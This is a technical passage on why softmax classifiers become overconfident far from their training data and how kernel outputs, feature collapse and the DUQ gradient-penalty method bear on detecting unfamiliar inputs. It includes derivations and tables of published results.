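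Feeding separate scores into a softmax without weights makes a poor classifier. An input at its class's centre, with a score of 1 for that class and 0 for nine others, gets a confidence of e / (e + 9), or 0.23. Multiplying the scores by 10 first raises this to 0.9996. Larger weights increase A in Theorem 3.2, but the distance grows so slowly with A that they are usually worth using.

### A softmax over squared distances

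Another way to combine distances with a softmax looks almost the same and loses the protection completely. It uses the negative squared distance itself as the logit:

fₖ(x) = −‖x − cₖ‖² / 2σ²

Since this is the logarithm of the kernel score, the softmax of these logits is sₖ / Σⱼ sⱼ, the kernel scores divided by their sum. It seems a natural way to turn scores into probabilities. Expanding the square gives

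−‖x − cₖ‖² / 2σ² = −‖x‖² / 2σ² + cₖ · x / σ² − ‖cₖ‖² / 2σ²

The term −‖x‖² / 2σ² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves an ordinary linear classifier with weight vectors cₖ / σ² and constants −‖cₖ‖² / 2σ². The gaps between its logits grow linearly along a ray, and its confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction, as it does for a ReLU network in its outermost regions.

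Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, derived this equivalence for a classifier that learns new classes from a handful of examples. It represents each class by a centre, the average feature vector of its examples, and applies a softmax to the negative squared distances from the input's features to the centres. They found that the classifier worked well despite the equivalence, and suggested that the feature network provides all the nonlinearity needed. That is reasonable for accuracy, because dividing by the sum in the softmax doesn't change which centre is nearest. But the division discards how near that centre is, which a rejection threshold depends on.

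For a one-dimensional example, put the centres of two classes at +1 and −1 with σ = 1. The gap between the logits is

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

At x = 10, the kernel score of the nearer class is exp(−81/2), about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the other class scores even less. The softmax over negative squared distances depends only on the gap of 20 between the two exponents and gives a confidence of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. The table also includes the softmax over the kernel scores themselves, which is the design in Theorem 3.2 with weights of 1.

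| Input x | Highest kernel score | Softmax over kernel scores | Softmax over negative squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.704 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.645 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.534 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.500 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

All three columns are computed from the same two distances. The kernel score and the softmax over kernel scores both peak at the centre and fall beyond it, the first towards 0 and the second towards 0.5. The last column rises throughout.

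Grabec's *The Normalized Radial Basis Function Neural Network* shows that, in the general two-centre case, an average of two values weighted by the normalised kernels reduces exactly to a tanh of a linear function of the input. Far from the centres the tanh saturates, and the output settles at the value attached to one of them. Grabec also conjectures that normalised kernel networks and perceptrons with the same number of adjustable parameters model relations in data equally well. If so, the normalised network has no advantage far from the training data either.

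Giving each class its own length scale stops the squared norm from cancelling, but the result is worse. Suppose the class at −1 in the example has σ = 2 and the class at +1 has σ = 1. At x = 10 the logits are −121/8 = −15.1 for the class at −1 and −40.5 for the class at +1. The classifier picks the class whose centre is farther away, with a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻¹¹. Far enough from the centres, the class with the longest length scale has the largest logit in every direction.

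Adding a positive constant to the denominator, as in sₖ / (Σⱼ sⱼ + 0.1), restores the fall to 0. In the original example, this gives 0.81 at x = 1 and about 10⁻¹⁷ at x = 10. The constant acts as the score of an extra "none of these" class that has no centre, so its score does not fall with distance. Someone still has to choose a constant that suits the typical scores of familiar inputs.

### Open and closed separation surfaces

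Gori and Scarselli reached a similar conclusion about neural networks two decades before Hein and colleagues, by studying the shape of a network's decision regions rather than its confidence. They were interested in verification as well as recognition. A verification system decides whether an input belongs to its claimed class, for example whether a signature matches a name, so it fails if it accepts unrelated inputs.

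Their theorem shows that sigmoidal networks with no more hidden units than inputs always have open separation surfaces, so they cannot enclose data that form ordinary clusters. In a network with one hidden layer, one output and at least two inputs, each hidden unit depends on the input only through a weighted sum tᵢ. If there are fewer sums than inputs, or if the weight vectors are linearly dependent, then moving the input in some direction changes none of the sums. The output is constant along that direction, so the separation surface extends to infinity.

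Otherwise there are exactly as many sums as inputs, and for any values of the sums there is an input that produces them. Starting from an accepted input, raising every sum tᵢ with a positive output weight and lowering every one with a negative weight only increases the output, so every input along this path is accepted, however far it goes. The opposite changes lead from a rejected input to rejected inputs at any distance. A bounded surface could not separate accepted from rejected inputs that far out, so the surface must extend to infinity.

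*Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Seck and colleagues, 2023) defines the "closing number" of a kind of region as the smallest number of such regions whose overlap can be bounded and have positive volume. In n dimensions, the closing number is n + 1 for half-spaces, which are the regions that sigmoid and ReLU units mark out. It is n for slabs (the points within a fixed distance of a flat surface) and 1 for Gaussian kernels. In the plane, the enclosed regions are a triangle, a parallelogram and a circle, respectively. For images of 784 pixels, enclosing a region takes at least 785 half-spaces or a single Gaussian kernel.

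Having n + 1 half-spaces doesn't guarantee a closed region, because they also have to face in suitable directions. For example, three half-planes leave an open region if two of them have parallel edges and face the same way. Lau and colleagues see no reason to expect half-space units to form closed regions, even in layers with more than n + 1 of them.

Gori and Scarselli also showed that checking for closed surfaces is NP-hard when there are more hidden units than inputs. In practice, someone who has trained such a network can search for a direction in which its acceptance region extends to infinity. Finding one proves that the surface is not closed, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is closed. For the kernel network of Theorem 3.2, the corresponding check only requires adding up differences between weights to get A, and the theorem then gives a radius.

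These results add to the ReLU theorem because they concern the shape of the accepted region, which can be unbounded even in a sigmoidal network whose confidence never approaches 1. But the ReLU theorem holds for any number of hidden units, so adding units cannot fix a softmax classifier built from ReLUs.

Closed decision surfaces do not prevent high confidence far from the training data when a softmax chooses between classes. For example, a ReLU network with one input can have logits f₁ = 2 − |x| and f₂ = 0. Class 1 then has a closed region, the interval from −2 to 2. Everything outside it belongs to class 2, and at x = 100 the confidence in class 2 is about 1 − e⁻⁹⁸. Closing one class's region only assigns distant inputs to another class, unless the classifier can reject an input from every class.

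### Tables of measurements

Kernels on raw inputs are still practical when the inputs are tables of measurements. Lau and colleagues tested several methods for telling attacks from normal use in records of network traffic. The methods that learned from labelled attacks were trained only on denial-of-service attacks, and the test added three other types. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores the proportion of attacks in the test set.

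| Attack type | Random ranking | SVM with Gaussian kernels | One-class SVM | Network of Gaussian units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (seen in training) | 0.435 | 0.959 | 0.779 | 0.356 |
| Probe | 0.200 | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.213 |
| Remote access | 0.220 | 0.524 | 0.760 | 0.228 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.405 | 0.010 |

A support vector machine (SVM) with Gaussian kernels scores an input by a weighted sum of kernels on selected training inputs, plus a constant. It was the best of the three on the attacks it had trained on. A one-class SVM models only normal traffic. With Gaussian kernels, it accepts an input only if a sum of kernels with positive weights exceeds a positive threshold, so its acceptance region is bounded. The one-class SVM did better on all three unseen attack types, and far better on privilege escalation, but it missed more of the familiar attacks.

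The network built from Gaussian units scored barely above a random ranking on the three unseen types and below it on denial of service. A network of the same kind did well on a two-dimensional toy problem, averaging 0.97, but on medical records with 21 measurements it scored 0.103 overall, against 0.615 for a network of half-space units. On 1,024-dimensional features from a pretrained image network, classifiers with Gaussian outputs could not fit their training data.

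Lau and colleagues argue that Gaussian kernels placed directly on the inputs are too local, which impedes learning in high dimensions. A kernel far from all the data outputs nearly 0 for every example, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about which way to move it. The number of kernels needed to cover a region also grows quickly with dimension. If ten kernels cover an interval, a square needs a hundred at the same spacing, and 21 dimensions would need 10²¹. Real data fill only a small part of the space, so fewer kernels are needed, but the number still grows with the variety of the data. An SVM avoids much of this trouble by placing its kernels on training inputs, so every kernel is near data.

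### Pixels

Images add a further difficulty, because the distance between the pixel values of two images is a poor indicator of whether they show the same thing. No choice of centres or training method easily fixes this.

A plain digit 1 can be drawn as a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 high, on a black image of 28 by 28 pixels. Moving the stroke 2 pixels to the right switches 40 pixels off and 40 on, so the new image is √80 ≈ 8.9 away from the original. Erasing the stroke changes only 40 pixels, a distance of 6.3. Adding a bar of 16 white pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, at a distance of 4. Whatever the length scale, a kernel centred on the original image gives the 7 the highest score, then the blank image, then the shifted 1, so any threshold that accepts the shifted 1 also accepts the other two.

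More centres would help, for instance one for each position of the stroke. But digits also vary in slant, thickness and size, and the number of combinations multiplies with each kind of variation, of which photographs have far more.

The choice of γ runs into the same problem. With γ = 1, A = 20 and ten classes, confidence is near 0.1 at any distance above 2.31. Brightening every pixel of an image by 0.1 moves it 2.8, so a slightly overexposed copy of a training image may be rejected. With γ = 0.01, the distance in the theorem is 23.1. A uniformly grey image is at most 14 from any valid image, and uniform noise at most about 16, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either. With γ = 0.1, the distance is 7.3. The theorem then guarantees low confidence on typical noise, which lies at least 8 from every image, but also on the shifted 1, unless the training data contain a closer match.

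For these reasons people seldom put kernels on raw pixels. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) notes that distance in input space is less meaningful for images, and describes the practical solution of passing the image through a deep network and measuring distances between its features. The bound on the acceptance region then holds for the features, but may not hold for the images, depending on the network.

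## A kernel output on learned features that accepts far-away inputs

A ball around a centroid in feature space can accept a bounded or an unbounded set of inputs, depending on the feature map. The two-input network from the softmax case is small enough for us to compute this set exactly.

### Two centroids on the two-input network

The network's hidden units now serve as its features:

z = (max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁))

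Training inputs near (2, 0) and (−2, 0) have features near (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the centroids are (2, 0) for class one and (0, 2) for class two. The length scale σ is 1.

The input (20, 0) has features (20, 0), which are 18 away from the nearer centroid. Its score is exp(−162), about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹, so it falls below any usable threshold. A softmax output on the same two units gives it a confidence of 0.999999998.

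Neither hidden unit depends on x₂, so the input (2, 1000) has features (2, 0), the centroid of class one. It scores 1, the highest possible score, although it lies about 1,000 units from the training data.

A threshold of 0.5 gives each ball a radius of 1.18. To the right of the vertical axis the features are (x₁, 0), at distance |x₁ − 2| from the first centroid. Inputs on or to the left of the axis are at least 2 from that centroid and score at most 0.135. The accepted set for class one is therefore

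0.82 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.18, with any x₂

This region is an infinite vertical strip, and the region for class two is its mirror image, so the kernel output still accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. It accepts far fewer of them than softmax does. The two strips cover about 0.3% of a disc of radius 1,000 around the origin, whereas the softmax classifier with a threshold of 0.85 accepts 99.8% of it.

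### The features along a ray

Hein and colleagues called it a "very important open problem" to find a guarantee like their kernel theorem for a class of neural networks. They did not analyse kernel outputs on learned features. The derivation below starts from their Lemma 3.1, which shows that every ray eventually stays in a single linear region, but its result is not in their paper. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) also follows a ReLU feature map along a ray, but with a Bayesian linear classifier on top.

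A ReLU feature map is itself a ReLU network, so the lemma applies to it. From some point on, the ray x₀ + αv stays in one region, where φ(x) = Mx + b for a fixed matrix M (with one row per feature) and a fixed vector b. The features there are

φ(x₀ + αv) = αu + d, with u = Mv and d = Mx₀ + b

The vector u gives the speed and direction in which the features move as the input moves along the ray.

If u is not zero, the distance from the features to a centroid cₖ is at least α‖u‖ − ‖d − cₖ‖, which grows without limit as α increases, so the score approaches 0. If u is zero, the features stay at d and the score stays at exp(−‖d − cₖ‖² / 2σ²). If that score is above the threshold, the classifier accepts every input farther along the ray.

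If M is nonzero, the directions it sends to zero form a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. As in the softmax proof, a random direction has probability 0 of lying in such a subspace. Along almost every ray, the kernel score therefore falls to 0, while the softmax confidence of a ReLU network rises to 1.

The exception is an outer region in which M is zero and the features are constant. With the features max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), for example, every point in the lower-left quadrant of the plane has features (0, 0). If the training inputs of one class lie in that quadrant, the centroid of their features is (0, 0), and the classifier accepts the entire quadrant with a score of 1.

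### Every ray leaves, but the strip goes on

In the two-input network, the accepted set is unbounded even though the score is eventually below 0.5 on every ray from the origin. On the vertical axis, both features are 0 and the score is 0.135. On any other ray, |x₁| grows without limit and the score falls toward 0.

This happens because rays close to the vertical leave the strip very late. A ray one degree from the vertical is inside the strip between distances 47 and 182, and a ray a tenth of a degree from the vertical is inside it between 471 and 1,821. Each ray eventually leaves, but there is no single distance by which all of them have left, so the strip is unbounded.

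The ray that starts at (2, 0) and goes straight up never leaves the strip, and the score along it is always 1. The claim about almost every ray does not apply to it, because its direction is on one of the slices that M sends to zero.

Random testing would probably miss the accepted far-away inputs. At a distance of 1,000 from the origin, a point in a random direction has a 0.15% chance of landing in one of the strips, so a test of 100 such points would find no accepted input 86% of the time.

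### A condition that bounds the accepted set

The accepted set is bounded if, in every unbounded linear region of the feature map, Mv ≠ 0 for every direction v that runs to infinity inside the region. A direction v runs to infinity inside a region if a point in the region can move along v forever without leaving the region.

To prove this, suppose the accepted set is unbounded. It then contains a sequence of inputs whose distances from the origin grow without bound. Since there are finitely many regions, infinitely many of these inputs lie in one region Q. Dividing each of those inputs by its length gives vectors of length 1, and a subsequence of these vectors converges to a single direction v.

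A point in Q can move any distance in the direction v without leaving Q. Q is defined by inequalities of the form n · x ≤ t. Dividing each one by the length of x and letting that length grow gives n · v ≤ 0 in the limit, so moving along v never increases n · x.

Also, Mv = 0, because the features Mx + b of accepted inputs all lie in the balls around the centroids, so both the features and b go to 0 when divided by a growing length. Q therefore contains a direction that the condition rules out, which completes the proof.

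The argument also shows that the accepted set is unbounded if and only if some region contains an accepted input and a direction v with Mv = 0 that runs to infinity inside the region. Moving from that input along v changes neither the features nor the score, so an unbounded accepted set always contains an infinite ray with a constant score, like the one that goes up from (2, 0).

The network's width also matters, because if the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, any accepted set is unbounded, for the same reason as in Gori and Scarselli's sigmoidal networks. For ordinary outputs, *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) gives a stronger theorem, which it credits to several groups. If a ReLU network has at least two inputs, a single output and no hidden layer wider than the number of inputs, its decision regions are either empty or unbounded for any threshold.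 *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) reports the same pattern in small networks. Those with a hidden layer as wide as the input learned unbounded regions, while one extra unit was enough for perfect test accuracy with two or three inputs.

This theorem does not carry over to kernel outputs, because the kernel applies another nonlinear function to the features. With the two features max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) and a centroid at (2, 2), a threshold of 0.5 accepts only a disc of radius 1.18 around (2, 2). With the centroid at (0, 0), the same features and threshold accept the whole quadrant where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, so whether the accepted set is bounded can depend on where the centroids are.

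Even a single learned feature can be enough for a kernel output to reject far-away inputs. For example, four ReLU units can compute |x₁| + |x₂|, which grows in every direction, so a kernel on this feature accepts only a bounded set of inputs.

### Features that level off

The ray argument relies on features that can move arbitrarily far from the centroids, which some feature maps do not allow. Layer normalisation, which helped the two-input softmax classifier, makes a kernel output worse. It gives every input to the right of the axis the features (1, −1), which is also the centroid. The kernel therefore gives (2, 0), (20, 0) and (1,000,000, 0) the same score of 1, and the accepted strip widens to a half-plane.

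Tanh units have a similar effect. With the features tanh(x₁) and tanh(−x₁), the input (20, 0) is only 0.05 from the centroid of class one and scores 0.999. A kernel output therefore no longer falls to 0 along rays when it is applied to bounded features. The score still falls if the features of unfamiliar inputs move to a different part of the bounded range, but distance from the training data is not enough to lower it.

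### Slow features and bounded images

Suppose the two-input network gets two more units, max(0, 0.001x₂) and max(0, −0.001x₂), and both centroids have zeros in the new coordinates. It needs both units, because with only the first, the strip would still extend downwards without bound. With both, the condition holds in all four quadrants, and the accepted set for class one is an ellipse.

The ellipse is 2.35 wide and 2,355 high. The input (2, 1000) scores 0.61 and is inside it, while (2, 2000) scores 0.135 and is outside. Along a ray that starts at a centroid, the score drops below 0.5 once the features have moved 1.18, which happens at an input distance of 1.18 / ‖u‖. That distance is about 12 if ‖u‖ is 0.1 and nearly 1,200 if ‖u‖ is 0.001. With a small nonzero u, inputs far enough along the ray are still rejected, but that can require a distance greater than any input will ever reach.

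Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels are never more than 28 apart, so if the features move by at most 0.001 per unit of input distance, they can differ by at most 0.028 between any two images. If one image's features sit exactly on a centroid, an image 28 away from it would still score at least 0.9996. For a threshold of 0.5 to reject any image, the features would have to move by an average of at least 0.042 per unit of distance from the first image.

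The outermost linear regions may contain no valid images, so the boundedness condition is of little use for judging an image classifier. The important question is which images share features at ordinary distances.

### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort and colleagues used the name feature collapse for the mapping of unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. The strip is an extreme case, since every input on a vertical line has identical features.

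This also happens in trained networks, not only in ones written by hand. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on two clouds of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through its feature map. The map squeezed the plane onto a single line. One marked point, far from both clouds in the input space, landed on top of a class in the feature space, so it could not be identified as unfamiliar by measuring distances on those features.

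A kernel classifier can accept inputs far from the training data because its loss depends only on the training inputs. In the 2020 kernel classifier, the loss falls as each training input's features move closer to the centroid of its own class and further from the others. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, the loss does not determine what happens to inputs elsewhere.

The loss can also encourage collapse. For the correct class it contains the term −log sₖ, which equals ‖z − cₖ‖² / 2σ². The term is smallest when all inputs of a class have the same features, so any difference that remains in the features, such as the slant of a digit, adds to the loss.

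Suppose the two-input network has an extra feature wx₂, where x₂ has a variance of 1 in the training data and is unrelated to the class. The extra feature adds w²/2 to the average loss when σ = 1, so gradient descent shrinks w towards 0. If x₂ is instead always 0 in the training data, like the corner pixels of handwritten digits, then w has no effect on the loss. It keeps its random initial value, or shrinks if the training includes weight decay, so any remaining sensitivity to x₂ comes from the initialisation.

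A network can even drop information that is relevant to the class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) argues that cross-entropy does not necessarily encourage a network to keep all the variation that depends on the task. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data, a network that uses only x₁ classifies perfectly, but it gives the contradictory input (2, −2) the same features as (2, 2).

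Two theoretical papers go further and predict complete loss of irrelevant features under idealised conditions. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) derives it from a particular alignment between a layer's activations and the gradients of the loss. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider training sets from a single domain, such as X-rays. They split each input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show that the image is an X-ray. They assume that the two are independent and that training minimises

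I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, y is the class, and β sets the balance between the terms. Keeping domain features in z raises the first term and cannot raise I(z; y), because every training image has the same domain. The minimum therefore contains no domain information.

Yang and colleagues' claim that this loss is inevitable is too strong for real networks, because ordinary training does not minimise this expression directly. They acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice, and their experiments show partial loss. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, classifiers trained on medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

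They also measured distances to the nearest training images in the features of a network pretrained on varied images, without further training on the narrow dataset. With these distances, they accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, compared with 38.9% for a network they had fine-tuned on the narrow dataset. The two networks had different architectures, so training on a single domain may not explain the whole gap. The pretrained features were worse for detecting new classes from the same domain, with 79.7% accepted, compared with 61.8% for the fine-tuned network.

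New classes that resemble familiar ones are a harder test of learned features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class centre after adjusting for how widely the features spread in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The features the network had learned for telling cats from vehicles did not separate dogs from cats.

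Li and colleagues also estimated the best separation that features can offer. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no deployed system has. On the harder sets, these classifiers still could not separate the two cleanly, and Li and colleagues describe the remaining error as irreducible for any method based on features. This is not quite right, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, and a ball around a centroid might separate images that no flat boundary can. The result is still good evidence that the features overlap.

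Besides collapse, they found that a distance combining hundreds of feature directions can hide the difference between unfamiliar inputs and the training data, even when the features contain it. Keeping only the directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

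### Should a classifier reject (1, 1000)?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues ask whether ignoring a variable is a mistake. In their example, x₁ and x₂ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it, so the best possible classifier uses only x₁. The input (1, 1000) is unfamiliar because its second value is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. The kernel classifier from the start of this case would give it the same features, (1, 0), and the same score, 0.61, as the input (1, 0), and would accept it at a threshold of 0.5.

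Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that if the variables are medical measurements, an abnormal value of x₂ is presumably important and the classifier should flag it. But if x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it, however extreme it gets.

We cannot tell from the training data which of these is the case. Suppose that in one world the sign of x₁ always determines the label, while in another the rule reverses whenever |x₂| > 10. A normally distributed x₂ has about a 10⁻²³ chance of being that large, so even a billion training examples would look the same in both worlds. The classifier would also have the same test accuracy in both, but on (1, 1000) it would usually be right in the first world and wrong in the second.

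*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows more generally that learning-theoretic guarantees for detecting unfamiliar inputs need assumptions about the distributions involved. In this example, the assumption has to come from someone who knows what x₂ measures.

The case for accepting far-away inputs is stronger when there are many irrelevant variables. If each record has 100 of them, and each is independently abnormal in 1% of records, 63% of records contain at least one abnormal value. A classifier that rejected all of these records would be nearly useless, although most of its predictions on them would have been correct.

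*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can discard valid predictions and accept wrong ones, and recommends judging a monitor by whether it catches the classifier's errors. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) provides some support for this from medical images. Scores based on features were better than scores based on confidence at identifying unfamiliar inputs, but worse at identifying wrong predictions.

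The case for rejecting is that, if nobody knows whether x₂ matters at extreme values, having a person check (1, 1000) takes a few minutes, while a wrong diagnosis may do much more harm. Van Amersfoort and colleagues find it natural to prefer the decisions of a generative model, which learns what the inputs themselves look like. Such a model would flag (1, 1000), but it would also flag the planet's temperature, because it does not learn that this variable is irrelevant.

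In a table of measurements, a person who knows that x₂ matters can check its range separately, so the feature map doesn't have to be sensitive to it. This check doesn't work for images, because no single pixel has a meaning of its own. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore make the feature map more sensitive to changes in the input. They acknowledge that this can reduce accuracy, since the network must represent changes that may be irrelevant to the class. When they know a change is irrelevant, they instead build invariance to it into the network, for example by using convolutions, which treat a shifted image the same way as the original.

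## Class centroids trained with a gradient penalty

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues built this extra sensitivity into a classifier they called deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), because it estimates uncertainty from one pass through one network instead of several networks or random passes. DUQ uses the kind of kernel outputs that LeCun and colleagues put on convolutional networks in 1998. Researchers soon abandoned those outputs for softmax because the centroids were unstable and the training signal faded far from them.

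The sensitivity comes from a gradient penalty. Without the penalty, DUQ was worse than an ordinary softmax network at distinguishing house numbers from the photographs it had trained on.

### Scores and radii

DUQ's score for class k is

sₖ = exp(−‖Wₖz − cₖ‖² / 2nσ²)

where n is the number of coordinates in the centroid cₖ and Wₖ is a learned matrix that class k applies to the features z. The classifier picks the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty.

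Dividing by n averages the squared differences over the coordinates. If D is the root-mean-square distance, ‖Wₖz − cₖ‖ / √n, the score is exp(−D²/2σ²), and it reaches a threshold τ exactly when

D ≤ σ √(2 ln(1/τ))

On both image tasks below, σ was 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore accepts inputs whose features are within a root-mean-square distance of about 0.118 of a centroid. This radius is 0.046 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.215 at a threshold of 0.1. In the larger network, whose feature vectors have 512 coordinates, a root-mean-square distance of 0.118 is a Euclidean distance of 2.66.

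The radius is meaningful only relative to how far apart the network spreads the features of different inputs. Multiplying Wₖ, cₖ and σ by ten makes the radius ten times larger and leaves every score unchanged, so the radius alone doesn't measure distances between inputs.

Each class has its own matrix, so different classes can discard different features. Colour is useful for identifying a frog but much less so for a car. With a single shared feature space, cars of all colours could be close to one centroid only if the feature map discarded colour for every class. The car matrix can instead discard colour while z keeps it for identifying frogs. But a matrix that maps some direction to zero also stretches its class's ball into an infinite tube in feature space, like the strip in the two-input network.

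### The loss and the moving centroids

The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For an input of class y it is

L = −log s_y − Σ log(1 − sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other classes. An input that scores 0.8 for its own class and 0.1 for each of two others has a loss of 0.22 + 0.21 = 0.43.

The first term equals D²/2σ², so it pulls harder on features that are further from their centroid. With a loss such as (1 − s_y)², the pull would nearly vanish at large distances. At D = 1 and σ = 0.1, the score is about 2 × 10⁻²² and the slope of this loss is practically zero, so gradient descent would make almost no progress. The other terms push features away from the wrong centroids, but only at close range. At D = 0.3, a wrong class scores 0.011 and adds only about 0.011 to the loss.

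Gradient descent trains the feature map and the matrices, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a running average of the transformed features Wₖz of its class. After each batch of training inputs, DUQ updates a count Nₖ and a sum mₖ:

Nₖ ← γNₖ + (1 − γ) × (number of class-k inputs in the batch)

mₖ ← γmₖ + (1 − γ) × (sum of their Wₖz)

and sets cₖ = mₖ / Nₖ. If every batch contains the same number of inputs from class k and γ = 0.999, the new centroid is 99.9% the old one and 0.1% the batch average. After about 690 batches, half of the original centroid's weight remains. Weight decay keeps the features and centroids from drifting ever further out.

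### The two-sided penalty

The gradient penalty is

λ (‖∇ₓ Σₖ sₖ‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ consists of the rates at which the sum of the scores changes with each input coordinate, and its length is the rate of change in the steepest direction. The penalty is 0 when that length is 1, so that a step of 0.01 in that direction changes the sum by about 0.01. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss.

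The one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σₖ sₖ‖² − 1), penalises only scores that change too quickly.

| Squared length of the gradient | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.56λ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9λ | 3λ |

The one-sided and two-sided penalties both keep the scores smooth, which helps a classifier generalise. However, a network that gives every input the same features has a gradient of 0, which only the two-sided version penalises. Earlier gradient penalties, going back to one by Drucker and LeCun in 1992, pushed the gradient towards 0. DUQ's target of 1 comes from a 2017 method for training image generators.

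The penalty also works against the classification loss, because a kernel score is flat at its peak. An input whose features are exactly at the centroid has a gradient of practically 0, however sensitive the features themselves are, so it incurs the full penalty λ. With λ = 0.5, this adds as much to the loss as a score of 0.61 for the correct class. If the features are slightly off the centroid, at D = 0.05, the score is 0.88, and the gradient has length 1 if the features move straight outwards by 0.23 for each unit the input moves. The network can satisfy the penalty and still score its training inputs highly, but it can't place all of them exactly on the centroid.

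### Two moons

Van Amersfoort and colleagues first tried the penalty on two moons, a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. They trained a ReLU network with three layers of 20 units on 1,000 points, using σ = 0.3 and λ = 1, and coloured the plane by the highest score at each location.

With no penalty or a one-sided penalty, the network was certain in places very far from the data, and blobs of high certainty stuck out from the crescents. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high on the crescents and low everywhere else, including the gap between them. An ensemble of softmax networks was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the classes, because its members had all learned nearly the same boundary and rarely disagreed.

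The maps show a clear difference but not its size, because the researchers scaled the colours separately for each figure and gave no scores at specific distances. They also found that the maps looked right only when σ was between 0.05 and 0.5, although accuracy was the same outside that range. Accuracy on two moons therefore cannot be used to detect an acceptance region that is too large. The researchers note that Gaussian processes, an older kernel method, produce a similar map on this dataset.

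### Clothing against digits, photographs against house numbers

The first image test used a small convolutional network, with FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) as the familiar data and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the unfamiliar data. The second used a residual network, ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 (photographs) as the familiar data and SVHN (house numbers) as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the AUROCs, with λ = 0.05 for the first test and λ = 0.5 for the second.

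| Method | Clothing against digits | Photographs against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ with penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Likelihood ratio (generative model) | 0.994 | 0.930 |

On the clothing images, nearly all of the improvement over softmax came from the kernel output, which raised the AUROC by 0.105 on its own. The gradient penalty added 0.007, about the standard deviation between runs.

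On the photographs, the kernel output without the penalty scored 0.045 lower than softmax. Adding the penalty raised the score by 0.066, which put DUQ ahead of the single softmax network and level with an ensemble of three, at 0.926. The results without the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.032, against 0.007 for softmax, so a single run could score above or below softmax. Still, this is good evidence that a bounded region in feature space is not enough. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that photographs of one class vary so much that the loss pushes the network to collapse diverse inputs onto the centroid.

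These figures are more credible because the researchers used batch normalisation statistics from the training data, as a deployed classifier would have to. Batch normalisation can also rescale activations using statistics from the current test batch, but in a batch made up entirely of digits, these would differ so obviously from those of clothing that detection would be artificially easy.

In their plot of the DUQ scores, most photographs scored very close to 1, while the house numbers were spread evenly over the whole range. They concluded that unfamiliar inputs end up away from all the centroids. That is too generous, because if the spread were exactly even, a threshold of 0.5 would accept half of the house numbers and a threshold of 0.9 would accept a tenth. The high AUROC reflects how tightly the familiar photographs cluster near 1, so a useful threshold would need to be much higher than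 0.5.

### Choosing σ and λ without the test data

A fair test cannot use the unfamiliar test images to tune the method, since nobody has them in advance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose σ only by accuracy on held-out familiar images. They trained with λ = 0 and several values of σ up to 1, and 0.1 was the most accurate both times. They acknowledge that this may not be the best σ for rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

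The penalty tends to lower accuracy, so accuracy cannot be used to choose λ. The λ chosen for the clothing images was the one that best separated them from a third dataset, NotMNIST, which consists of letters in many typefaces.

| λ | Accuracy on clothing | AUROC against letters | AUROC against digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
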